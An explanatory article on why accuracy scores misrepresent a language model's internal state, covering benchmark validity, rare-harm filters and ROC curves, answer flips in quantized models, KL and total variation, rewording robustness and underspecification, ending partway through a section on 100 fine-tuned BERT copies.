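# Accuracy as a measure of a model's internal state: how the score misleads and what else can be measured

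## What does an accuracy score tell you about a model?

Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model gets right. It is the usual way to report how well a machine-learning system works, but people also use it as evidence for things it doesn't measure. A developer who has compressed a language model to run on cheaper hardware may cite an unchanged score as evidence that the model itself is unchanged. A company may cite a high score on a safety test as evidence that its model is safe. Both draw a conclusion about the model from a sample of its outputs, and either conclusion can be wrong.

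To compute accuracy, a tester takes *n* questions with known answers, gives a 1 to each output that matches the answer and a 0 to each that doesn't, and averages the marks:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is its correct answer and $f(x_i)$ is the model's output. The bracket equals 1 when the output matches the correct answer. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and see how researchers score binary classifiers. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of the conferences, but not at the one on health.

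A neural network consists of weights, numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. The network combines a question with these weights in layer after layer of arithmetic, and the intermediate results are its activations. The last layer produces output probabilities, which in a language model means one for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Some rule uses those probabilities to pick an answer, which is then marked right or wrong. The model's state is made up of the weights, the activations they produce and the dispositions to behave that these support, including dispositions toward inputs nobody has tried yet.

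Accuracy is a coarse measure of a model's internal state. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 gets the same score as one that gives it 0.99. Researchers can instead look at the probabilities directly, or train small classifiers called probes on the model's activations.

Accuracy is also a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the property someone cares about. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and separated each into the property it is meant to measure, the task and the metric. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is a set of grade-school word problems, and its metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. The score counts only these matches, so treating it as a measure of reasoning requires a separate argument.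 Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence that their scores measured the intended property.

### Three claims that rest on one number

People use a single accuracy score to support three claims: that the model did this well on these questions, that it will do about as well elsewhere, and that it reached its answers in a particular way, such as by working them out rather than recalling them.

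NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed list of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across the wider population of questions from which the list might have come. A model's score is nearly a direct record of the first, but the second is more uncertain because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. If a model gets 80% on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 5.5 points either way. Two models can therefore differ reliably on the list even when the evidence that they differ on that kind of question is weak. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

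Generalized accuracy still concerns questions like those in the test, which researchers call in-distribution data. Out-of-distribution data differ from the test in some systematic way, and error bars from the original sample don't cover them. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam designed to be taken without a calculator. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how a language model will do on the same problems with larger numbers. Such shifts are common in deployment, and people trying to get a model to misbehave create some of them on purpose. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats the link between a score and behavior in deployment as a separate kind of validity that needs its own evidence, and cautions against policy decisions that take benchmark results alone as assurance of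 safety.

How a model reaches its answers is the hardest thing to infer from its accuracy score. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions about what follows from sentences with words like "probably" and "might". DeepSeek-R1 32B scored 55.6% and Qwen3 4B scored 56.9%. But when the right answer was Yes, DeepSeek-R1 32B was correct about 95% of the time and Qwen3 4B 27%. When it was No, DeepSeek-R1 32B was correct 22% of the time and Qwen3 4B 84%. DeepSeek-R1 32B leaned heavily toward Yes and Qwen3 4B toward No, and these biases have little to do with logic. Qwen3 0.6B scored 54.8% by answering Yes to nearly every question.

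Hasan and colleagues suggest reporting the worse of the two figures, which they call the competence floor. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it, so the result applies to direct answers and could differ with reasoning on. They found these habits by sorting the same marks by correct answer, without looking inside any network.

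Sorting won't always be enough, because right answers can have several origins. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes benchmark scores as a mixture of memorized test material, generalization within the training distribution and reliance on surface patterns. Exams for people depend on the test-takers not having seen the questions, but a model trained on much of the internet often has. People can also credit the wrong part of a system for a good score. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, describes an experiment in which Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three forecasting systems built around one. The much smaller systems that remained did as well or better, so the language model wasn't what made the forecasts good.

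A low score can also mislead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. A model that can't produce the answer format a test requires may still assign more probability to the right completion than to the wrong one. In that case, a score of zero reflects the format more than the capacity. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue more generally in *Position* that a benchmark result is an inference about capability, not a direct measurement, so evaluators should state the theory that justifies the inference.

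### When the thing that matters is rare

Accuracy can also be a poor summary of how a model performs on the items it was tested on. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests and 100 of them are dangerous. Its operator can choose between a filter that flags nothing and one that catches 90 of the dangerous requests but also flags 300 harmless ones.

| | Flags nothing | Catches 90, with 300 false alarms |
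|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests caught | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Harmless requests passed | 9,900 of 9,900 | 9,600 of 9,900 |
| Correct decisions | 9,900 | 9,690 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 96.9% |

By accuracy the filter that does nothing wins by two points. Almost anyone running the chatbot would prefer the other.

This is because accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Flores and colleagues assign a penalty of *c* to each false alarm and 1 − *c* to each miss, and define regret, *R*, as the average penalty per decision. When *c* is one half, accuracy equals 1 − 2*R*, so ranking filters by accuracy is the same as ranking them by regret with equal penalties. Unequal penalties can change the ranking. In the example, the working filter prevents 90 misses and adds 300 false alarms, so it has lower regret whenever a miss is more than three and a third times as bad as a false alarm.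 That condition is easily met when a miss lets through a bomb recipe and a false alarm annoys a user.

Real dangers are often rarer than one in a hundred. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. A detector that never flagged a message would be 99.95% accurate on that traffic. OpenAI also explained that a useful detector has to allow some false alarms, because when a condition is very rare, even a good test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The working filter in the table also raises more false alarms than correct flags, since only 90 of its 390 flags are real.

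### ROC curves, and what accuracy has going for it

None of this is new. Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998), in *The Case against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*, argued that accuracy was a poor basis for comparing learning algorithms and that researchers should use ROC curves instead. ("ROC" stands for receiver operating characteristic, a term from signal detection.)

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone sets the threshold above which the system flags a request. Each threshold gives a hit rate, the share of dangerous requests flagged, and a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless requests flagged. A ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. The do-nothing filter is at the bottom left corner, with both rates at zero. The working filter, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, is close to the top left corner,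 where a perfect filter would be. Random guessing traces the diagonal. Because each rate is calculated from only one kind of request, the plot doesn't depend on how rare dangerous requests are.

Provost and Fawcett later argued in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that accuracy makes sense when the classes are fairly balanced and stay that way, and when both kinds of error are equally serious, which they thought almost never happens. They also reported that the researchers in the 1998 study had compared several learning algorithms on ten standard datasets. On one dataset, a single algorithm had the best curve at every point. On the other nine, the best choice depended on the class balance and how serious each kind of error was, so a ranking by accuracy that held under one set of conditions could reverse under another.

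A curve is awkward to put in a table, so people often reduce it to the area underneath, the AUROC. This is the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a random positive case (a dangerous request, say) than to a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUROC has the advantage that it doesn't depend on class balance, but like accuracy, it is a single number and can hide differences between models. Provost and Fawcett imagine two models ranking 100 cases, half of them positive. One recognizes 20 of the positives and puts them at the top of its list, while the other recognizes 20 of the negatives and puts them at the bottom. Both order the remaining cases at random, and both have an AUROC of 0.7. A reviewer with time for only the top ten cases would find ten positives with the first model and about six with the second.

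Accuracy still has advantages. *ROC vs. Accuracy vs. AROC*, machine-learning researcher John Langford's write-up of a discussion with Provost, lists arguments for each side. Everyone understands what accuracy means and how one more mistake changes it. It extends easily to many classes, while ROC curves get difficult at three. Accuracy measures the decisions a classifier makes, while a ROC curve also includes decisions it would have made if errors were weighted differently. Accuracy is also statistically steadier when one class is small. In the filter example, the hit rate is based on 100 requests and is uncertain by about six points either way, while accuracy is uncertain by only about a third of a point.

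Langford thought the strongest opposing argument was that a system with a good ROC curve lets its operator trade misses against false alarms later, once they know how much each kind of error matters. He added that this is an argument for building systems that rank cases, more than for a particular way of grading them. That seems right, and it narrows the complaint. Where the relative harm of each error is known, a weighted version of accuracy that counts each miss for more would have picked the right filter. The unweighted score misleads when one rare error matters most, which is common in safety.

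### Masking and Goodhart effects

Another filter catches all 100 dangerous requests and raises 100 false alarms. It makes 9,900 correct decisions, so its accuracy is 99.0%, the same as that of the filter that flags nothing. This is an example of masking, in which a score stays the same while the property of interest differs or changes, without anyone having tried to raise the score.

Language models with similar accuracy can differ in ways the score hides. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares four models whose accuracy on GSM8K lies within 2.8 points. The share of questions they answer correctly under practically every rewording differs by up to 11.1 points. Across all the models in the study, however, accuracy and this stricter measure gave similar rankings, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.93 depending on the benchmark. Accuracy is a decent guide to which models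 are much better than others, but a poor one when the gap is only a few points, as it is in many real choices. Similar accuracy can also hide internal differences. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), pairs of networks with different training histories reached nearly the same accuracy, about 98.5%, but differed in their internal representations and disagreed on about 3% of predictions.

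A Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the weakening or reversal of the link between a proxy and its goal once someone selects or trains on the proxy. Suppose the operator collects candidate filters and keeps the most accurate one. If the candidates are the two in the table, the operator discards the one that works, even though nobody has cheated. Bean and colleagues point out that when a whole field works to improve on one popular benchmark, the techniques that remain in use are those that suit that benchmark, and scores can rise through overfitting even if no test question leaks into training. The size of the effect depends on the statistical relation between proxy and goal and on how strong the selection is.

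Goodhart effects occur only when people select on the score, while masking can occur without that selection. A finer measurement can fix masking, as the hit rate does for the two filters that tie at 99%. It may help against a Goodhart effect only until people start selecting on it too.

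## How can accuracy stay the same while a model's answers change?

A change in accuracy is the difference between the number of questions a model starts getting right and the number it stops getting right. Both numbers can be large while the difference is small. Suppose a developer compresses a model that answers 630 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. The compressed copy gets 32 of those 630 wrong. It also gives new answers to 49 of the 370 questions that the original missed, and 20 of these new answers are right. Accuracy falls by 1.2 points, from 63.0% to 61.8%, even though 81 answers change, 52 of them from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

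If *G* is the number of questions gained, *L* the number lost and *n* the number asked, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{G - L}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{G + L}{n}$$

A flip is a change between two versions of a model on the same item. The formula counts only changes from right to wrong or wrong to right, so it leaves out the 29 questions on which the copy gave a different wrong answer. Other researchers count every change in a model's most probable next token, right or wrong, so flip rates from different studies aren't always comparable.

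The two accuracy scores narrow down the flip rate very little. If the original and the copy both score 63%, the flip rate can be anywhere from zero to 74%. At 74%, the copy gets all 370 of the original's wrong answers right and misses 370 questions that the original got right. Once both models have taken the test, a tester can find the true figure by comparing their marks question by question, which takes almost no extra work.

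### Flips in compressed models

Quantization, the most common way to compress a language model, rounds each weight so that it takes up fewer bits, often 4 or 8 instead of 16. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) were the first to describe flips in large language models compressed this way. They applied six quantization schemes to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and compared each compressed model with its 16-bit original on seven sets of test questions. Accuracy mostly stayed within two percentage points of the original's, while flip rates reached 13.6%.

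The table gives some of their results for Llama 2 chat models. MMLU tests academic and professional knowledge using questions with four options each, and PIQA tests common sense about the physical world.

| Model | Test | Compression | Change in accuracy (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | GPTQ, 8-bit | +0.08 | 0.60% |
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.30 | 4.15% |
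| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −2.36 | 13.62% |
| Llama 2 7B | PIQA | bitsandbytes, 4-bit | 0.00 | 6.09% |
| Llama 2 70B | MMLU | bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −0.78 | 5.65% |

On MMLU, the GPTQ and bitsandbytes 8-bit copies of the 7B model differ by only 0.4 points in accuracy, but the bitsandbytes copy has seven times as many flips. On PIQA, accuracy stayed the same while 6% of the marks changed.

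Flips were more common when the model had to write out a solution. An 8-bit copy of Llama 2 70B scored 54.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and the original scored 54.6%, but 14% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Other kinds of compression produced the same pattern. As Dutta and colleagues removed more of a model's final layers, its accuracy on MMLU hardly changed, but flips increased almost linearly.

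### Margins

It seems odd at first that the losses and gains nearly cancel. The original model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and when a wrong answer changes, only one of the three other options is right. Suppose every answer in the 1,000-question example had the same 8.1% chance of changing, and changed answers landed on the other options at random. The copy would lose 51 right answers and gain 10, so accuracy would fall by 4.1 points instead of 1.2.

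Wrong answers change more often than right ones, which Dutta and colleagues explain by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choice. Rounding the weights shifts the probabilities slightly, so an answer usually changes only if the top two options were already close. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B chat had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. The 4-bit copy changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. When a wrong answer changes, it becomes right more than a third of the time, presumably because the right option is often the runner-up. The published figures imply that about half did so here. Per 1,000 questions, the copy lost about 32 right answers and gained about 24.

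Accuracy falls when more answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. When Dutta and colleagues applied SmoothQuant to the version of Llama 2 7B without chat training, 28.5% of answers changed in one direction or the other, and accuracy fell by eight percentage points.

Later work supports the role of margins. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized copies of ten models for social bias, using scores that average over responses much as accuracy does. Responses about which a model was uncertain changed 10–20% of the time, while confident ones changed less than 2% of the time on most tests. They also trained models to be less certain before quantizing them and found that more responses flipped, which suggests that low confidence causes flips.

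The bias study also found that, on three of the tests, 13–21% of responses flipped without a statistically significant change in the overall score. The 21% comes from open-ended conversations judged by another language model, so some of those flips may be errors by the judge. Within these overall scores, bias grew by up to 18.6% for some social groups and shrank by up to 14.1% for others.

Losses can be just as uneven across tasks. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways, including quantization and pruning (the deletion of weights), and scored them on 16 short-answer tasks. Tasks on which the intact model had small margins failed first. Margin explained a median of 63% of the variation in how early a task failed, and it predicted this better than the intact model's accuracy did in six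 of the seven models where the two were compared. On tasks that required recalling facts, the models lost facts with rare answers first.

Whether a damaged model could answer correctly also depended on the format. Models could still choose the right answer from a list when they could no longer write it out, and could still write it out when they could no longer fit it into a template. Multiple-choice accuracy therefore measures one of the last abilities a model loses under compression. The order of failure that Wang and Bagci predicted didn't hold reliably for long tasks such as coding, and under GPTQ it didn't carry over from one model to another.

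### Flips without compression

Some flips are noise. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software and the other requests the machine is handling. An unchanged model can therefore give different answers to the same question, even if it always picks the most probable token.

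Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, object that Dutta and colleagues overlooked the flips that often occur without any compression. A flip count is hard to interpret until someone measures how many answers flip between runs of the original model. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a small decision-making model can shrink, mentions one remedy, used by Blagojevich and Sunderland, which is to subtract the flips that come from restarting a model, changing the batch of requests or switching the software that runs it.

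Kübler and colleagues also reject the assumption that an accuracy change of up to two points is negligible. The two versions answer the same questions, so the questions on which their marks agree cancel out, and only the flips carry information about whether one version is better. If compression has done no net harm, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then

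$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{flip rate}}{n}}$$

In the 1,000-question example, that is √(0.052 / 1,000), or 0.72 points. Someone who treated the two scores as independent would get 2.2 points and see nothing unusual in a drop of 1.2 points. The better test, which goes back to the statistician Quinn McNemar in 1947, calculates the probability that 52 tosses of a fair coin would come up "loss" at least 32 times. That probability is about 6%, so the drop is suspicious but not conclusive. With many more questions and the same proportions, it would be conclusive. Kübler and colleagues report that, with their version of the test, they can confidently attribute drops as small as 0.3% to real degradation.

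The 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B chat scored 0.78 points lower than the original on MMLU. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error for the copy is about 0.2 points, and the drop is almost four times that. The loss was probably real, and comparing the accuracy scores question by question was enough to detect it, which weakens part of the case against accuracy. But this test detects only net harm, so a copy with 300 gains and 300 losses would pass.

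### From shifted probabilities to changed answers

Developers who release compressed models often report how the output probabilities have changed, since this doesn't require test questions with known answers. One traditional measure is perplexity, which depends on the average logarithm of the probabilities a model gives to the actual words of a text. Like accuracy, it can hide changes, because increases for some words cancel decreases for others. When Dutta and colleagues added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama 2 13B chat, perplexity stayed at 5.70, but the share of words for which the model's top choice was correct fell from 61% to 22%.

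KL divergence and total variation avoid this cancellation by comparing the two models' probabilities directly. If the original gives a token probability *p* and the copy gives it *q*, then at each position in a text

$$\text{KL} = \sum p \log\frac{p}{q} \qquad\qquad \text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum |p - q|$$

where the sums run over all tokens that could come next. Researchers then average over positions. Total variation (TV) is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. KL divergence has no upper limit and no such simple reading.

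Neither measure determines whether a particular answer flips. Suppose the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and the copy gives them 0.48 and 0.52. Total variation is 0.07, and the top token changes. If the probabilities instead go from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.88 and 0.12, total variation is still 0.07, but the top token stays the same. These measures can therefore be linked to flips only on average, over many positions.

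Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured the link between total variation and flips in 802 altered copies of 19 models. The alterations included quantization, pruning, removing layers and adding random noise to the weights. The original and the copy read the same text, so they always predicted the next token from the same preceding words, and a flip meant that their top tokens differed. The flip rate divided by total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. So if total variation is 0.04, about 4% of the top tokens have usually changed.

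A small disturbance of size ε shifts a model's logits, the scores it gives each token before computing probabilities, by amounts proportional to ε. The gap between the top two logits therefore also shifts in proportion to ε. The top token changes if the gap shrinks by more than its original width. If narrow gaps of every width are about equally common, the share of positions with a gap narrower than the shift is proportional to ε. About half of the shifts widen the gap, which halves the number of changes in the top token but keeps it proportional to ε.

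Total variation adds up the sizes of the changes in probability, so it is also proportional to ε. KL divergence behaves differently. If the copy gives a token probability *p* + *d*, expanding the logarithm for small *d* gives

$$\text{KL} \approx -\sum d + \frac{1}{2}\sum \frac{d^2}{p}$$

Probabilities add up to one, so the changes *d* add up to zero and the first sum is zero. The squared terms remain, and they grow with ε². Doubling the disturbance therefore doubles the flips and total variation but quadruples KL, so flips grow with the square root of KL.

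This doesn't yet explain why the ratio of flips to total variation is close to 1, and not 3 or 0.2. Take a simple case in which only two tokens compete. If the gap between their logits is *g*, the top token has probability σ(*g*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)), and a small shift *s* in the gap moves about σ(*g*)(1 − σ(*g*))*s* of probability. Let ρ be the share of positions per unit of gap, and suppose it is the same at every width that matters. Then

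$$\text{flip rate} \approx \frac{\rho s}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{TV} \approx \rho s\int_0^\infty \sigma(g)\,(1-\sigma(g))\,dg = \frac{\rho s}{2}$$

The integral is 1/2 because σ rises from 1/2 when the gap is zero toward 1 as the gap grows. The two quantities are equal, so their ratio is 1.

In real text, unlike in the simple case, wide gaps are rarer than narrow ones, which raises the ratio. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. Almeida Felicio found that these effects largely offset each other because both are stronger in text that makes a model less certain.

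The ratio is a pattern seen in common kinds of compression, and other changes could break it. If a model gave its top two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 at every position, moving 0.011 from the first to the second would change every top token with a total variation of only 0.011. Almeida Felicio also registered predictions in advance and tested them on new material. On computer code, the ratio stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models retested from the original study. It mostly held for three models new to the study, but fell to 0.91 on code for one of them.

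KL is also hard to compare across reports, because it is usually averaged over tokens, and the number of flips depends on how the divergence is spread among them. Ten tokens with a KL of 0.01 each have the same average as one token with 0.10 and nine with zero. But if the chance of a flip at each token is proportional to the square root of its KL, the second case has about a third as many flips. In GSM8K solutions, a model is nearly certain of most tokens, so the divergence is concentrated in a few of them, while in ordinary prose it is spread more evenly. As a result, the ratio of flips to the square root of average KL varied fourfold across models and texts.

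Almeida Felicio compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When the copies came from different models and texts, the one with the lower KL had more flips in 11% of cases, while the one with the lower total variation had more flips in 1%. For copies of one model measured on one text, the copy with the lower KL had more flips in only 0.2% of cases. KL therefore works well for comparing copies within a single report, but using it to compare copies across reports is risky.

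### Does the change do harm?

KL and total variation don't use the correct answers, so they can't distinguish improvements from mistakes. Almeida Felicio compares two pruned copies of Gemma 3 4B that had the same KL on GSM8K and nearly the same flip rate. The copy pruned by removing the smallest weights lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the copy pruned with a method called Wanda gained 4.8.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of flips, *V*, from the share of them that are gains, *f*:

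$$\text{accuracy of copy} = \text{accuracy of original} + \frac{V(2f - 1)}{n}$$

In the 1,000-question example, *V* is 52 and *f* is 20/52, which gives the drop of 1.2 points. Nikolić and colleagues examined whether KL predicts *V* or *f*, using 28 quantized copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B on tasks including coding, mathematics and following instructions. Across all the copies, those with a higher KL tended to have lower average scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among copies close to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from zero. KL still correlated with the number of flips among these copies (0.94 and 0.55), but it had no clear relation to whether the flips were gains.

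The result for close copies needs some caution because the researchers set the cutoff for "close" so that the correlation below it wouldn't be significant, which is partly circular. They then defined close copies as those that kept at least 99% of the original's average score, and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. But these copies were selected for having nearly equal scores, so there was little difference for KL to predict, and there were only 18 of them for Qwen and 22 for Devstral. There is good evidence that KL can identify badly damaged copies. It is less certain whether KL can help choose among good ones, and these data don't support relying on it for that.

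Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, report a result more favorable to KL. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of several models and tested the models on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, coding and retrieval. Every model kept its original accuracy while KL stayed below 0.01. With somewhat more noise, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to KL. The two findings are compatible because adding more of the same noise tends to increase both flips and harm, whereas Nikolić and colleagues compared copies that several publishers had made with different recipes.

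A KL below 0.01 still allows many answers to change. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), which is about 0.07 when KL is 0.01. With a ratio near 1, as many as 7% of the top tokens could change while accuracy stayed the same. The threshold also may not hold for texts other than those on which Helcig and colleagues measured it, since the same KL can correspond to very different numbers of flips.

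Helcig and colleagues found that a copy of Qwen3-8B averaging 4.72 bits per weight matched the original's average benchmark score but generated 2.2% more reasoning tokens on GSM8K problems, which makes it more expensive to run. A 5.70-bit copy, which they had chosen for an average total variation of at most about 0.01, generated no more reasoning tokens than the original.

Dutta and colleagues tried to find out whether people would notice a difference in conversation. They had GPT-4 grade responses to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Llama 2 70B chat scored 7.43 out of 10, and its six quantized copies scored between 6.80 and 7.23. But one copy of the 13B model beat its original by 0.35 points, which the researchers attributed to grading noise. Similar noise could have raised the 70B original's score, which all six comparisons depend on. The researchers also read some of the responses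 and found the compressed models clearly worse, though they acknowledge this judgment was subjective. They describe flips as a warning that a model's behavior has changed, a change that may or may not lead to visible harm.

How much flips matter depends on what the model is for. Accuracy may be enough if a company will use a compressed model only on questions like those in the test. But if the company wants to rely on a safety review of the original, it needs evidence that the compressed model behaves the same way, and flips are evidence that it doesn't, even when the newly right answers balance the newly wrong ones. Flips, KL and total variation also measure only outputs, so they don't show whether compression weakens internal signals of danger.

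### One model, many wordings

Answers can also change when the model stays exactly as it was and someone rewords the question. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* defines the *accessibility* of a question, *A*, as the probability that a model answers correctly when someone picks a wording at random from those with the same meaning. Two further measures describe what happens over *k* wordings:

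$$\text{Access@}k = \text{average of } 1-(1-A)^k \qquad\qquad \text{Reliable@}k = \text{average of } A^k$$

Access@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* wordings of a question gets a right answer, and Reliable@*k* is the chance that all of them do. Both are averaged over questions. When *k* is 1, both equal average accessibility, which is the expected accuracy when each question is asked in one randomly chosen wording.

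Suppose model A is always right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the rest, while model B is right 60% of the time on every question.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accessibility | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Access@5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Reliable@5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

A programmer who can automatically check each answer and retry would prefer model B, while someone whose software acts on every answer unchecked would prefer model A.

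To measure accessibility in real models, Kazem Faghih and his coauthors had GPT-4.1-mini reword benchmark questions, and used other language models to check that the meaning hadn't changed. Human annotators agreed with those checks about 97–98% of the time. The researchers found 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by no more than two points. In 53% of these pairs, one model scored higher on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5.

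That figure is less surprising than it sounds, because some reversals are built into any comparison of models with nearly equal averages. For two wordings, 1 − (1 − *A*)² + *A*² equals 2*A*, so Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the average accessibility. If two models have the same average, a lead on one measure means an equal deficit on the other. The size of the reversals therefore matters more than their number. Both gaps exceeded two points in 11 of the 118 pairs, and in eight of those pairs both were statistically significant. In the largest case, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost identical averages on MMLU, but Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

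Rewording a question also adds disagreement beyond the randomness that Kübler and colleagues describe. Faghih and his coauthors asked four models the same questions repeatedly, sometimes in the same words and sometimes in different ones, with the same random sampling in both cases. Different wordings produced more disagreement in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% with different wordings.

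Accessibility can also shift when developers change a model. Switching on step-by-step reasoning in six Qwen3 models lowered their accuracy on MMLU by an average of 3.0 points, but 25% of the questions became more accessible and 32% became less so. The share of questions the models answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. Some of the smaller shifts could be noise, since the median question had only seven to ten wordings, depending on the benchmark. A language model wrote the rewordings, so they may also differ from what users would type.

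Accuracy is much better at ranking the full set of models. Kendall's tau between accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly in every wording was 0.83 to 0.93. Tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the two rankings agreed on more than nine pairs in ten. But in 40 of 164 pairs within three points of each other in accuracy, the more accurate model answered a smaller share of questions correctly in every wording. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of those 40.

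## Can two models with the same accuracy work differently inside?

Two models can give the same answers on a test for different reasons, because a test constrains a model's weights only through the inputs it contains. Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels using two numbers. One, *a*, describes the animal's shape, and the other, *b*, describes the ground. Each is +1 if it suggests a cow and −1 if it suggests a camel. The model computes

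$$s = w_1 a + w_2 b$$

and answers "cow" when *s* is positive. If every cow in the photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, *a* and *b* are always equal, so *s* is $(w_1 + w_2)a$. Any two weights with a positive sum then give perfect accuracy. With weights of 1 and 0, the model uses only the animal. With weights of 0 and 1, it uses only the ground. More photographs of the same kind won't separate these two models, but a cow on a beach will. There *s* equals $w_1 - w_2$, which is positive only if shape counts for more than ground.

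D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. They compare this to a system with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. If the procedure selects models only by their score, it returns an arbitrary one of these models, even when some of them rely on the right features.

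In a more familiar problem, relying on the wrong feature gives the best score. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, which may have used information missing from the image, so the most accurate model on that data had to use them. Training such a model again would be likely to produce the same flaw. Underspecification instead produces different flaws in models trained the same way, so researchers can detect it by training several copies that differ only in the random seed (the number that determines arbitrary choices such as the starting weights), confirming that their scores match, and comparing them on stress tests designed to expose what they rely on. D'Amour and colleagues did this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from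 health records, and found underspecification in all four.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already run an experiment of this kind with BERT, an early language model from Google. They fine-tuned it 100 times, each time training the same trained model further on a dataset named MNLI to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

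A model can do well on MNLI by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. Here, the model answers "implied" whenever all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. It therefore wrongly answers "implied" for "The doctor visited the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer visited the doctor". The researchers tested all 100 copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that includes many like this one and on which guessing would score 50%.

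| Test items | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, new examples | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, word overlap, shortcut gives the right answer | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| HANS, misleading prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| HANS, misleading passive sentence | 0% | 1% | 4% |

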